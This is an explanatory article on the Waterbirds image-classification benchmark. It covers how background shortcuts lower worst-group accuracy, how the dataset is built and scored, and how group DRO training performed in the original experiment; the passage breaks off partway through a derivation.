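# The Waterbirds benchmark: how bird images on mismatched backgrounds test worst-group accuracy

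## Background: shortcuts, groups and two ways of counting accuracy

Researchers use Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures, to check whether an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into classes, recognises the bird or the scenery behind it. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues introduced it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto photographs of land or water. The classifier has to label each picture "waterbird", which includes gulls, pelicans and mallards, or "landbird", which covers every other species in the collection.

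A person can easily recognize a gull in front of a bamboo forest, but a classifier trained in the ordinary way on the Waterbirds pictures will quite often label it "landbird". Sagawa and colleagues opened their slides on the work with a mistake of this kind. The same classifier does well on waterbirds with water behind them, so it seems to have learned to use forests and lakes as cues when it was supposed to learn about the birds.

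### How training rewards the background

The classifier is a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set by training on examples. Developers split their labelled pictures into three parts. They train the network on the training set. They use the validation set to compare settings that training does not adjust, such as how long to train, and keep the settings that score best, a step called model selection. They use the test set only at the end, to measure the final score.

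The standard way to train is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. For each training picture $x_i$ with correct label $y_i$, a loss $\ell$ measures how far the network's output is from the label. ERM looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss over all $n$ pictures as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

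Average loss weights every training picture equally and doesn't depend on whether the model uses the bird or the background. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of each class of bird appears on its matching background. A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" on water and "landbird" on land therefore gets 95% of the training pictures right, so it can have a low average loss.

Training can settle for the background even though a rule based on the bird could get every picture right. The usual explanation is that the background is easier to learn. Colour and texture are enough to tell a lake from a forest, while telling a tern from a landbird of similar size takes finer detail. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, state that ERM will favour the background if it is the easier feature to learn. Also, once the model can classify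 95% of the pictures correctly from the background, only the other 5% still produce much loss, so training pushes the model only weakly towards learning the bird. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, observe that the most common classification loss encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

The link between background and class is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but is not part of the task. The core feature is the one the task is about, here the appearance of the bird itself. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a spurious correlation in place of the core feature.

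Calling the background "spurious" is a judgement about the task, though. Real gulls do spend their time near water, so a birdwatcher can reasonably use the sea as a clue when identifying a distant bird. Ye and colleagues raise the same doubt about the whole field, noting that context is sometimes useful and that removing all reliance on it may not be the best strategy. Waterbirds' creators chose to label each image by the bird's species, whatever the background.

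### Four groups, two accuracies

The two classes of bird and two backgrounds form four groups. Landbirds on land and waterbirds on water are the majority groups, while landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups. A group label records both the class of bird and the background in a picture. Some training methods use group labels, but the network never receives them at test time.

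Write $\text{Acc}_g$ for the accuracy of a classifier $f$ on group $g$, the fraction of that group's $n_g$ test pictures that it gets right:

$$\text{Acc}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

The bracketed term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy are then two ways of boiling four numbers down to one:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{avg}} = \sum_{g} p_g \, \text{Acc}_g \qquad\qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{wg}} = \min_{g} \, \text{Acc}_g$$

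Here $p_g$ is the group's share of the training set. Mismatched pairs were deliberately made far more common in the test set than in the training set, so that accuracy on them could be measured reliably. Weighting each group's test accuracy by $p_g$ corrects for this difference and gives an estimate of accuracy on data like the training data, which a plain count of correct test answers would not provide.

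The slides by Sagawa and colleagues include error rates for each group, which we can use as a worked example. The training shares below are calculated from the group counts in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026). The last column is calculated for an imaginary classifier that looks only at the background.

| | Share of training set | Ordinary trained network | Background-only rule |
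|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 95% | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 79% | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 60% | 0% |
| **Average accuracy** | | 97.3% | 95.0% |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | 60% | 0% |

The network in the middle column misclassifies four in ten waterbirds on land. Because that group carries so little weight in the average, these mistakes lower the network's average accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The background-only rule is an extreme case, since it misclassifies every mismatched picture and still averages 95%.

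The trained network does not rely on the background alone. If it did, it would get no waterbirds on land right, and it gets 60% of them. Some of the low worst-group score is probably due to the imbalance between the classes. Landbirds make up about 77% of the training set, which favours "landbird" in doubtful cases. The network does worse on waterbirds than on landbirds in both matched pictures (95% against 99.6%) and mismatched ones (60% against 79%).

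Different papers may also calculate average accuracy differently. Ye and colleagues list another measure in use, the unweighted mean of the group accuracies, which is 83.4% for the same network.

Worst-group accuracy matters because it is the lowest average accuracy that any mix of the four groups could produce. If the groups' proportions change after training, the new average is a weighted mean of the same four accuracies, which cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Sagawa and colleagues apply the same reasoning to losses in group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss. The guarantee from worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that someone has defined, and as Ye and colleagues point out, a classifier may give up one spurious correlation while coming to rely on another.

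### Overfitting and the usual network

Overfitting is one reason a network may keep using the background rule even though the mismatched training pictures contradict it. A network overfits when it fits its training pictures in ways that do not carry over to new ones. A large network has enough parameters to memorise each of the few waterbirds on land by some incidental detail. Its training loss then drops to nearly zero, but it still applies the background rule to pictures it has not seen.

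Regularisation refers to measures that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. A weight penalty, also known as an L2 penalty or weight decay, adds a term $\lambda \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$ to the loss, so that large parameter values lower the loss only if they reduce the error by more than they add to the penalty. Early stopping ends training before the network has fitted everything, typically when its score on the validation set stops improving. Researchers normally choose the penalty strength $\lambda$ or the length of training by validation score. On Waterbirds they must also choose whether that score is average or worst-group accuracy, since the setting that is best for one may not be best for the other.

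Researchers rarely train a network on Waterbirds from scratch. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) calls it practically impossible to train a very large model from scratch on a small dataset, and its example of a very large model is ResNet-50, the usual network for Waterbirds. Researchers usually start with a pretrained network, one already trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They replace the last layer, which gave a score to each of the 1,000 classes, with one for the new classes, and then continue training on the new pictures. This second stage is called fine-tuning. When it begins, the network can already pick out many shapes and textures. It has also learned something about scenery, because ImageNet photographs contain many links between objects and backgrounds.

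### Where the worry came from

By 2019, researchers had suspected for several years that image classifiers rely on backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues cite an example from *Why Should I Trust You?*, in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose the 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. They had deliberately made a bad classifier to find out whether people would notice. Of 27 graduate students with training in machine learning, 10 said they trusted it after seeing ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Only 3 did after also seeing which parts of each picture had led to the prediction. The experiment shows that shortcuts are possible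 and easy to overlook, but it isn't evidence of how common they are in classifiers that people intend to work well.

Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, came closer to that question. They covered the objects in ImageNet photographs with black rectangles and trained a network on what was left. The network named the missing object correctly 14.4% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. On a coarser version with 127 classes, it scored 41.7% and human volunteers scored 18.4%. Backgrounds evidently hold a lot of information about objects, although the rectangles still reveal each object's size and proportions. These results don't show whether ordinary networks use that information. Zhu and colleagues also trained a network on whole photographs, and it identified only 3.8% of the blacked-out objects, perhaps because it relied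 mainly on the objects or because the rectangles disrupted its predictions.

Wildlife cameras provided evidence from practical use. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a network on animal photographs from ten fixed cameras in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19% of new photographs from those places and 41% of photographs from places it had not seen, though the animals were much the same. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal cut the errors to 8% and 20%, but the ratio between them was no smaller, so learned scenery may not fully explain the gap. A new location changes the lighting as well as the background, and researchers cannot vary one while holding the other fixed in field photographs.

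A year after Waterbirds appeared, Geirhos and colleagues gathered cases like these into a general account. In their toy example, a network learns to separate stars from moons. In its training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but does no better than guessing when the shapes move, because it learned location instead of shape. They also point out, and this holds for birds too, that if the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, a shortcut and the intended rule can get the same score, and more testing of this kind won't distinguish them.

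### Why build the pictures by hand

Testing whether a model relies on the object or the background requires many pictures in which the two disagree. Ordinary photo collections contain few of these, and researchers can't control how often object and background agree in them. Sagawa and colleagues pasted birds onto scenes, which let them set the rate of agreement at 95% in training and produce as many mismatched test pictures as they needed. If the test set had the same proportions as the training set, a thousand test pictures would include only about 12 waterbirds on land, and one more mistake among those 12 would lower worst-group accuracy by about 8 points. Sagawa and colleagues also released the scripts, so others can change the backgrounds or the sizes of the groups.

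Pasting objects onto new backgrounds can itself lower accuracy, as Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) showed with ImageNet pictures in *Noise or Signal*. A pretrained ResNet-50 classified 96.2% of the original pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 82.3% when the objects were cut out and pasted onto backgrounds from other pictures of the same class, and to 76.3% with backgrounds from random classes. The cutting and swapping therefore lowered accuracy more than the mismatch did. This is less of a problem for Waterbirds, where every picture in every group is pasted and the network also trains on pasted pictures, so crude edges alone should not favour one group over another. Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on the pictures with randomly paired backgrounds. That network did barely better than guessing when shown backgrounds with no object, which is good evidence that reliance on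 backgrounds comes from the correlation in the training data.

Newer networks still have this problem. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models on objects pasted onto backgrounds that ranged from closely related to wholly unrelated. Every model's accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch grew, by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points across the full range. Natural scenery, which includes the oceans, lakes and two kinds of forest used in Waterbirds, accounted for most of the drop. Against some backgrounds, more often human-made ones, accuracy rose with the mismatch.

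## How the dataset was built and how it is scored

Waterbirds combines two older collections of photographs. The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Researchers normally use CUB to test whether a classifier can tell similar species apart, such as two kinds of gull. The backgrounds come from Places, a collection of about 10 million photographs sorted by type of scene. Sagawa and colleagues gave the combination its own name to avoid confusing its two-class task with CUB's 200-class one.

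### From photograph to composite

The first step in building the dataset was to sort the 200 species into two classes. A bird is a waterbird if it belongs to one of eleven kinds of seabird (albatross, auklet, cormorant, frigatebird, fulmar, gull, jaeger, kittiwake, pelican, puffin or tern) or one of six kinds listed as waterfowl (gadwall, grebe, mallard, merganser, guillemot or Pacific loon). All other birds are landbirds. Grebes and guillemots are not actually waterfowl, but this doesn't affect the labels because both lists go into the same class. The script that applies the lists looks for these names anywhere inside a species name, so it finds "tern" in "Western Meadowlark" and labels that bird a waterbird, as *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out.

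The next step was to cut the birds out. Every CUB photograph comes with a segmentation mask, which marks the bird pixel by pixel. Let $B$ be the bird photograph, $S$ the new scene, and $M$ the mask, with value 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere. The composite picture $X$ at pixel $u$ is then

$$X(u) = M(u)\,B(u) + \bigl(1 - M(u)\bigr)\,S(u)$$

Each pixel comes from either the bird photograph or the background photograph. The bird's original scenery, including the branch or wave it was sitting on, disappears except for any part the mask includes by mistake.

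The background scenes come from only four of the Places categories. Water backgrounds show an ocean or a natural lake, and land backgrounds show a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest. Land in Waterbirds is therefore always forest, never a beach, field or town. A classifier with high worst-group accuracy has been tested on only these four kinds of scenery, so it may do worse on other backgrounds.

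Finally, Sagawa and colleagues placed the birds on backgrounds, using the matching type for 95% of each class in the training set. Each CUB photograph appears only once, so no photographed bird appears on both backgrounds. The four groups therefore contain different birds, and a small part of any accuracy gap between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land may come from differences between the birds themselves. *Peel, Don't Whack* avoids this problem with a variant that puts each of the 5,794 test birds in every group. That variant also adds a watermark as a second shortcut, so its scores are not comparable with those on the original.

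### Training, validation and test sets

CUB has an official division into 5,994 training photographs and 5,794 test photographs. Sagawa and colleagues kept the test photographs for testing and randomly chose 20% of the training photographs as a validation set. This gives the following numbers of pictures:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
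| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| **Total** | **4,795** | **1,199** | **5,794** |

The same counts appear in papers that have little else in common. *ExMap* (2024) and *SAGE* (2026), which propose ways to reduce reliance on shortcuts, both report them. So do *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) and *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for editing the internal representations of image models.

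Only 240 of the training pictures are mismatched, and 56 of those are waterbirds on land. In the validation and test sets, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds. The four groups still differ in size because CUB contains far more landbirds than waterbirds. Each landbird group in the test set is about 3.5 times as large as each waterbird group, so *AIM* (2025) isn't quite right to describe the validation and test sets as equally distributed across the four groups.

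Sagawa and colleagues balanced these sets partly to measure accuracy on the rare groups more precisely. With the 95/5 split, the test set would have had about 64 waterbirds on land instead of 642. In the same paper, they trained classifiers to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. They could not add pictures of the rare group there, blond men, and the test set has only 180 of them.

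The other reason was to compare training methods fairly. Researchers use the validation set to choose each method's settings, and with very few mismatched pictures that choice would depend heavily on chance. Sagawa and colleagues warn that their arrangement is not typical. A developer with a real dataset would probably set aside a random part of the data, with the same skew as the rest, and would find it harder to choose settings by worst-group accuracy.

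The validation set has 599 mismatched pictures, about two and a half times as many as the training set, and all of them have group labels. This helps developers who tune a method on Waterbirds, and some later methods even train on the validation set. A method that does well under these conditions may do worse for a developer who has only a handful of such exceptions or doesn't know which pictures they are.

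### Copies that differ

Sagawa and colleagues released the pictures in a folder called `waterbird_complete95_forest2water2`, named for the 95% pairing and the two kinds each of forest and water. WILDS, a software package of datasets in which the test data differ from the training data, also includes the pictures. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness From the Perspective of Pre-Training* (2022) uses the WILDS copy and reports the same four training counts. Another copy, on the dataset and model sharing site Hugging Face, includes each bird's species.

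Sagawa and colleagues note that running their generation script again will not reproduce the same images, because the random seeds differ. Two research teams that use the script can therefore get different pairings of birds and backgrounds.

At least one version in use has a skewed validation set. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, list 898 landbirds on land, 47 landbirds on water, 13 waterbirds on land and 241 waterbirds on water for validation. Their training counts also differ slightly from the usual ones, with 3,486 landbirds on land and 1,069 waterbirds on water. The training and validation sets together contain 4,615 landbirds and 1,379 waterbirds in both this version and the usual one, so this looks like the same set of CUB photographs, divided afresh, with the 95/5 rule applied to validation as well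 as training. This split is closer to what Sagawa and colleagues consider a typical application. But with 13 waterbirds on land, a single mistake changes that group's validation accuracy by 7.7 points, so scores from methods tuned on this version should not go in the same ranking as those from methods tuned on the balanced one.

Other discrepancies may only be misprints. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists 1,018 waterbirds on water in training instead of 1,057, and a training total of 4,756. Either the copy of the dataset used there lacks 39 images, or someone mistyped the first number and calculated the total from it.

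Some papers also swap the names. In a table by Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, the 3,498 landbirds on land appear as waterbirds on water, and the 56 waterbirds on land appear as landbirds on water. Anyone who took this table literally would conclude that 77% of the training birds are waterbirds, when the true figure is 23%. The mistake probably has no effect on their scores, because programs identify the groups by number. In the usual coding, which Singh and colleagues set out, the class $y$ is 0 for landbirds and 1 for waterbirds, the background $a$ is 0 for land and 1 for water, and the groups run from 0 to 3:

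$$g = 2y + a$$

Under this coding, group 2 is the smallest training group whatever name a table gives it.

Researchers have also modified the dataset. *AIM* uses the standard version alongside one with a 100% correlation between bird type and background in training. The network never sees a mismatched picture in the 100% version, so the training labels are equally consistent with classifying the bird and classifying the background. Methods that give extra weight to mismatched training pictures have none to weight. *ExMap* includes a test on pictures with no background. The average accuracy of its ordinarily trained network drops from 98.1% on the standard pictures to 44.2% on these. Much of that drop presumably comes from relying on the background, but some may come from the unfamiliar look of the pictures, since the network had never seen a bird without scenery.

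### What the mismatched pictures can detect

The table compares the background-only rule, which gets every mismatched picture wrong, with some other simple rules. The first column of scores is the average accuracy across groups, weighted by each group's share of the training set. The second is the percentage of all test pictures that the rule gets right.

| Rule | Average, training shares | Average, raw test pictures | Worst-group accuracy |
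|---|---|---|---|
| Read only the background | 95.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Always answer "landbird" | 76.8% | 77.8% | 0% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Read only the bird, without error | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The background rule correctly classifies (2,255 + 642) / 5,794 of the raw test pictures, which is exactly half. A coin toss would have the same accuracy on average, but a much higher worst-group accuracy.

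A short calculation shows how little the weighted average can reveal. Suppose that a classifier gets every matched picture right, and a fraction $m$ of the pictures in each mismatched group. Then

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{avg}} = 0.950 + 0.050\,m \qquad\qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{wg}} = m$$

As $m$ rises from 0 to 1, the classifier goes from depending entirely on the background to not depending on it at all. Its worst-group accuracy rises by 100 points, but its average accuracy rises by only five. A difference between average accuracies of 97% and 98% could come from a 20-point difference on mismatched pictures, or from a small difference on ordinary landbirds that has nothing to do with backgrounds.

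But worst-group accuracy alone doesn't show why a classifier fails. A rule that always answers "landbird" also scores 0%, even though it ignores the background. Finding the cause requires all four group accuracies. A classifier that relies on the background does badly on both mismatched groups, while one that tends to predict the more common class does badly on both groups of waterbirds. Readers can't distinguish these causes when a paper reports only the average and the minimum.

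### The scoring convention, worked through

Take an invented classifier with these accuracies: 99.5% on landbirds on land, 80% on landbirds on water, 60% on waterbirds on land and 97% on waterbirds on water. Sagawa and colleagues would weight each of these by the group's share of the training set:

$$0.7295 \times 99.5 + 0.0384 \times 80 + 0.0117 \times 60 + 0.2204 \times 97 \approx 97.7$$

Counting correct answers over the raw test pictures gives a different result:

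$$\frac{2{,}255 \times (99.5 + 80) + 642 \times (60 + 97)}{5{,}794} \approx 87.3$$

The worst-group accuracy is 60% in both cases. The two averages differ by more than ten points, although they are computed from the same predictions.

The choice of average can even change whether a new training method appears to raise or lower average accuracy. Suppose it raises accuracy on waterbirds on land from 60% to 85%, lowers it on landbirds on land from 99.5% to 98.5%, and leaves the other two groups unchanged. The weighted average falls from 97.7% to 97.3%, because landbirds on land make up nearly three quarters of the training set. The raw average rises from 87.3% to 89.6%. One researcher could correctly report that robustness improved while average accuracy fell slightly, and another that both improved. Worst-group accuracy rises only to 80%, because landbirds on water are now the worst group.

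*An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* calls the weighted average common practice, and the dataset's Hugging Face page repeats the rule. Standard evaluation code just counts correct answers, however, so the weighting is easy to forget. A paper that reports an average of about 87% for an ordinary network on Waterbirds may well have used the raw test pictures. Holstege and colleagues report the unweighted mean of the four groups, which would be 84.1% for the first invented classifier.

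The weighting only corrects for the effect of the test set's extra minority-group pictures, such as waterbirds on land, on the average accuracy. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) presents it as a way to reduce the uncertainty caused by small minority groups, but it is the extra pictures that make the accuracy on those groups more certain. Training shares would be the wrong weights for a user who expects a different mix of pictures.

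A reported score also depends on how the researchers chose the final model. They usually keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set, as *Sufficient Invariant Learning* does. *ExMap* instead stops training its ordinary network when the weighted average on the validation set is highest, and Holstege and colleagues choose their regularisation strength by an average that counts the two classes equally. These differences could have a large effect on scores. *ExMap* reports 76.8% worst-group accuracy for ordinary training, while Idrissi and colleagues, who chose by worst-group accuracy, report 85.5% for the same kind of network. They also searched over different settings, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the selection rule, but the gap is larger than many of the gains that papers report for new methods.

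### How precise is a worst-group score?

A test set is a sample, and a different sample of birds and scenes would give a somewhat different score. If a classifier's true accuracy on a group is $a$, and the test set has $n$ independent pictures from that group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

About two thirds of samples would give a score within one standard error of the true accuracy, and about 95% would give one within two. Several methods that use group labels score near 87% on Waterbirds, so we can use that as the true accuracy:

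| Rare group | Pictures | Standard error at 87% |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water, test set | 2,255 | 0.7 points |
| Waterbirds on land, test set | 642 | 1.3 points |
| Blond men, CelebA test set | 180 | 2.5 points |
| Waterbirds on land, balanced validation set | 133 | 2.9 points |
| Waterbirds on land, skewed validation set | 13 | 9.3 points |

When waterbirds on land are the worst group, a reported 87% is thus compatible with a true accuracy of about 84% to 90%. The average is far more precise. For the first invented classifier above, the standard error is about 0.2 points for the weighted average, compared with 1.9 points for the 60% accuracy on waterbirds on land. Researchers who compare average accuracies to a tenth of a point therefore can't do the same with worst-group accuracy.

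Suppose one paper reports 87% for its method and another reports 88%, a difference of six or seven pictures out of 642. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2} \times 1.3$, or about 1.9 points, so the gap would have to be about 3.7 points to be significant at the usual 95% level. For a one-point gap to be significant, the test set would need about 8,700 waterbirds on land, but CUB has only 2,663 waterbirds in total, by the script's labels.

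That calculation is too pessimistic if both methods were tested on the same pictures, as they usually are. Some pictures are hard for every network, and mistakes that both methods make cancel out in the comparison, so only the pictures on which they disagree matter. Let $b$ be the number that only the first method gets right and $c$ the number that only the second gets right. The difference in accuracy is $(b - c)/n$, and its standard error is roughly $\sqrt{b + c}\,/\,n$. If $b$ is 23 and $c$ is 17, the first method is ahead by 0.9 points with a standard error of 1.0, which is weak evidence. If $b$ is 8 and $c$ is 2, the lead is the same but the standard error is 0.5, which is considerably better evidence. A one-point lead can therefore be meaningful, but checking this requires both methods' predictions for each picture, which a table of scores doesn't include.

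Many tables print a "±" after each score, but it often doesn't measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test pictures. Idrissi and colleagues trained every method five times and report the standard deviation across runs, which on Waterbirds ranged from 0.2 to 3.4 points depending on the method. These figures reflect chance in training, such as the order of the pictures and the starting values of the last layer. They do not reflect chance in the choice of test pictures, because all five networks were scored on the same ones. A method with a result of 85.6 ± 0.2 could easily score a point higher or lower on a new set of 642 waterbirds. In one of their comparisons, Sagawa and colleagues instead printed the binomial standard deviation, calculated with the formula above. It leaves out the variation between training runs, which a careful comparison needs to include along with the uncertainty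 from the test pictures.

Validation scores are even noisier, and researchers use them to choose between many candidates. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method. If all 50 had a true accuracy of 87% on waterbirds on land, and their errors on the 133 validation images were independent, the best would be expected to score about 93.5% by luck alone. Real candidates make many of the same mistakes, so the true inflation is smaller, and it doesn't affect the final result, which is measured on a separate test set. But the choice among settings of similar quality still depends partly on chance, and a method may lose a point or two on the test set because a worse setting happened to score higher on validation.

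Taking the minimum also biases the score slightly downward. If a classifier's true accuracy is 87% on both mismatched groups, the lower of the two measured accuracies will on average be about 0.6 points below that, because the score comes from whichever group happens to measure worse. This bias almost disappears when one group is clearly the worst, so it is most likely to lower the scores of methods that succeed in making the groups equally accurate.

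So a one-point difference on Waterbirds should normally count as a tie, and a ranking of methods by worst-group accuracy is unreliable wherever neighbouring entries are that close. Large differences are more reliable. Ordinary training scored 60% in the original experiment, more than eleven standard errors below 87%.

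## The original experiment: training for the worst group

The 60% score comes from the experiment for which Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds. They presented it in 2020 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They were mainly studying group DRO, the training method that minimises the loss of the worst-off group, and tested it on Waterbirds and two other datasets. These were CelebA, where blond men are the rare group, and MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words like "never" and "nobody" tend to appear when the sentences contradict each other. Group DRO greatly reduced the networks' use of shortcuts on these datasets, but mostly when the researchers also stopped the networks from fitting their training examples perfectly.

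### The objective

Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average training loss on group $g$, and $p_g$ the group's share of the training set. The ERM objective is then a weighted sum over the four groups:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{g} p_g \, L_g(\theta)$$

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead considers a whole set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions that the network might meet after training, and minimises the expected loss on the worst of them:

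$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y)]$$

The set $\mathcal{Q}$ is hard to choose. If it contains every distribution within some distance of the training data, training may reduce accuracy by preparing the network for cases that would never occur. Sagawa and colleagues allow only the proportions of the groups to change, so $\mathcal{Q}$ contains exactly the possible mixtures of the four groups. Other researchers had already used this version of DRO for changes in the mix of labels or data sources. The new part was applying it to networks large enough to fit all their training data.

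The worst mixture always consists of a single group, for the same reason that no mix of groups can have an average accuracy below the worst-group accuracy. If the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to 1, then

$$\sum_g q_g \, L_g(\theta) \;\le\; \max_g \, L_g(\theta)$$

with equality when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. The search over infinitely many mixtures therefore reduces to a comparison of four numbers:

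$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

A network might have a loss of 0.1 on landbirds on land, 0.9 on landbirds on water, 1.6 on waterbirds on land and 0.2 on waterbirds on water. Its average loss is 0.17 in the training proportions and 0.70 if the groups are equally common. The average is highest, at 1.6, on a test set of only waterbirds on land. ERM trains the network to reduce the 0.17 average, while group DRO trains it to reduce the 1.6 worst-group loss.

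### The algorithm

The obvious way to minimise the largest of four losses is to train on whichever group is worst at the moment. An earlier algorithm for group DRO did this, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm gives each group a weight and changes the weights gradually. In its simplest form, each step goes as follows:

1. Pick one of the four groups at random, with equal probability, and draw a training picture from it.
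2. Compute the loss $\ell$ on that picture and multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Rescale the four weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on the picture, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight.

In practice they used batches of 128 pictures instead of single ones. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, write the weight update for all groups at once, which makes it easier to follow by hand:

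$$q_g^{\text{new}} = \frac{q_g \exp(\eta_q L_g)}{\sum_{h} q_h \exp(\eta_q L_h)}$$

Here is one update for the losses above, with equal starting weights and a step size of 0.5:

| Group | Loss | Old weight | $\exp(0.5 \times \text{loss})$ | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.18 |
| Landbird on water | 0.9 | 0.25 | 1.57 | 0.26 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.6 | 0.25 | 2.23 | 0.37 |
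| Waterbird on water | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 0.19 |

If the losses stayed the same, the weight of waterbirds on land would reach 0.51 after a second update and 0.97 after ten. Normally their loss falls before that happens, because the network is now learning more from them, and then another group may gain weight. The weights settle when the groups that still carry weight have equal losses.

Each group's weight is divided among its pictures, so the weights of individual pictures differ much more than the group weights in the table. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 56 waterbirds on land. In ERM, each of these pictures counts the same. With equal group weights, each waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as each landbird on land, and after this one update it counts about 130 times as much.

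A high step size can make the weights collapse onto a single hard group. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026), which applies group DRO to lung scans, describes this happening in runs on small datasets and adds a term that pulls the weights back towards equality.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges when the loss is convex, meaning that the loss between any two parameter settings never rises above the straight line joining their losses. The remaining error then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps, so halving the error takes four times as many steps. The proof doesn't cover ResNet-50, because a neural network's loss isn't convex, but the algorithm still trained it without trouble. Using the algorithm added less than 5% to the running time.

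### Results on Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with both ERM and group DRO under three sets of conditions. The first followed standard practice, with a weak weight penalty ($\lambda = 0.0001$) and 300 epochs (passes through the training set). The second raised the penalty to $\lambda = 1.0$ and used a lower learning rate to keep training stable. The third returned to the standard settings but stopped after one epoch, or fewer than 40 batches.

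| Conditions | Method | Average, training | Worst group, training | Average, test | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ERM | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Standard | Group DRO | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | ERM | 97.6% | 35.7% | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Strong penalty | Group DRO | 99.1% | 97.5% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One epoch | ERM | 86.2% | 7.1% | 93.8% | 6.7% |
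| One epoch | Group DRO | 80.1% | 74.2% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Average test accuracy ranges from 93.2% to 97.4% across the six networks, while worst-group accuracy ranges from 6.7% to 86.0%. A developer who chose the network with the highest average accuracy would pick one of the two trained under standard conditions, not either of the two with the highest worst-group accuracy.

Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO brought "no improvements" in worst-group test accuracy under standard conditions. That is true for CelebA, where both methods scored 41.1%, and nearly true for MultiNLI, where group DRO was ahead by 0.7 points. It is wrong for Waterbirds, where their own table shows group DRO ahead by 16.9 points, far more than the choice of test pictures could explain. Their broader point still holds, because group DRO did much better on Waterbirds with a strong penalty or early stopping.

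Without group DRO, regularisation lowered worst-group accuracy. The strong penalty cut ERM's from 60.0% to 21.3%, and stopping after one epoch cut it to 6.7%. The one-epoch network's average accuracy of 93.8% is below the 95% that a classifier could get using only the background.

Oddly, the average accuracy in the one-epoch rows is lower on the training pictures than on the test pictures. Perhaps the training figures were recorded during the epoch, while the network was still improving.

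### Why group DRO needed regularisation

The standard conditions produced networks that classified every training picture correctly, with a training loss close to zero. Losses can't be negative, so if the average over all pictures is close to zero, the average within each group must be small too. More exactly, since $p_g L_g$ is only one part of the total,

$$L_g(\theta) \;\le\; \frac{1}{p_g} \sum_{h} p_h \, L_h(\theta)$$

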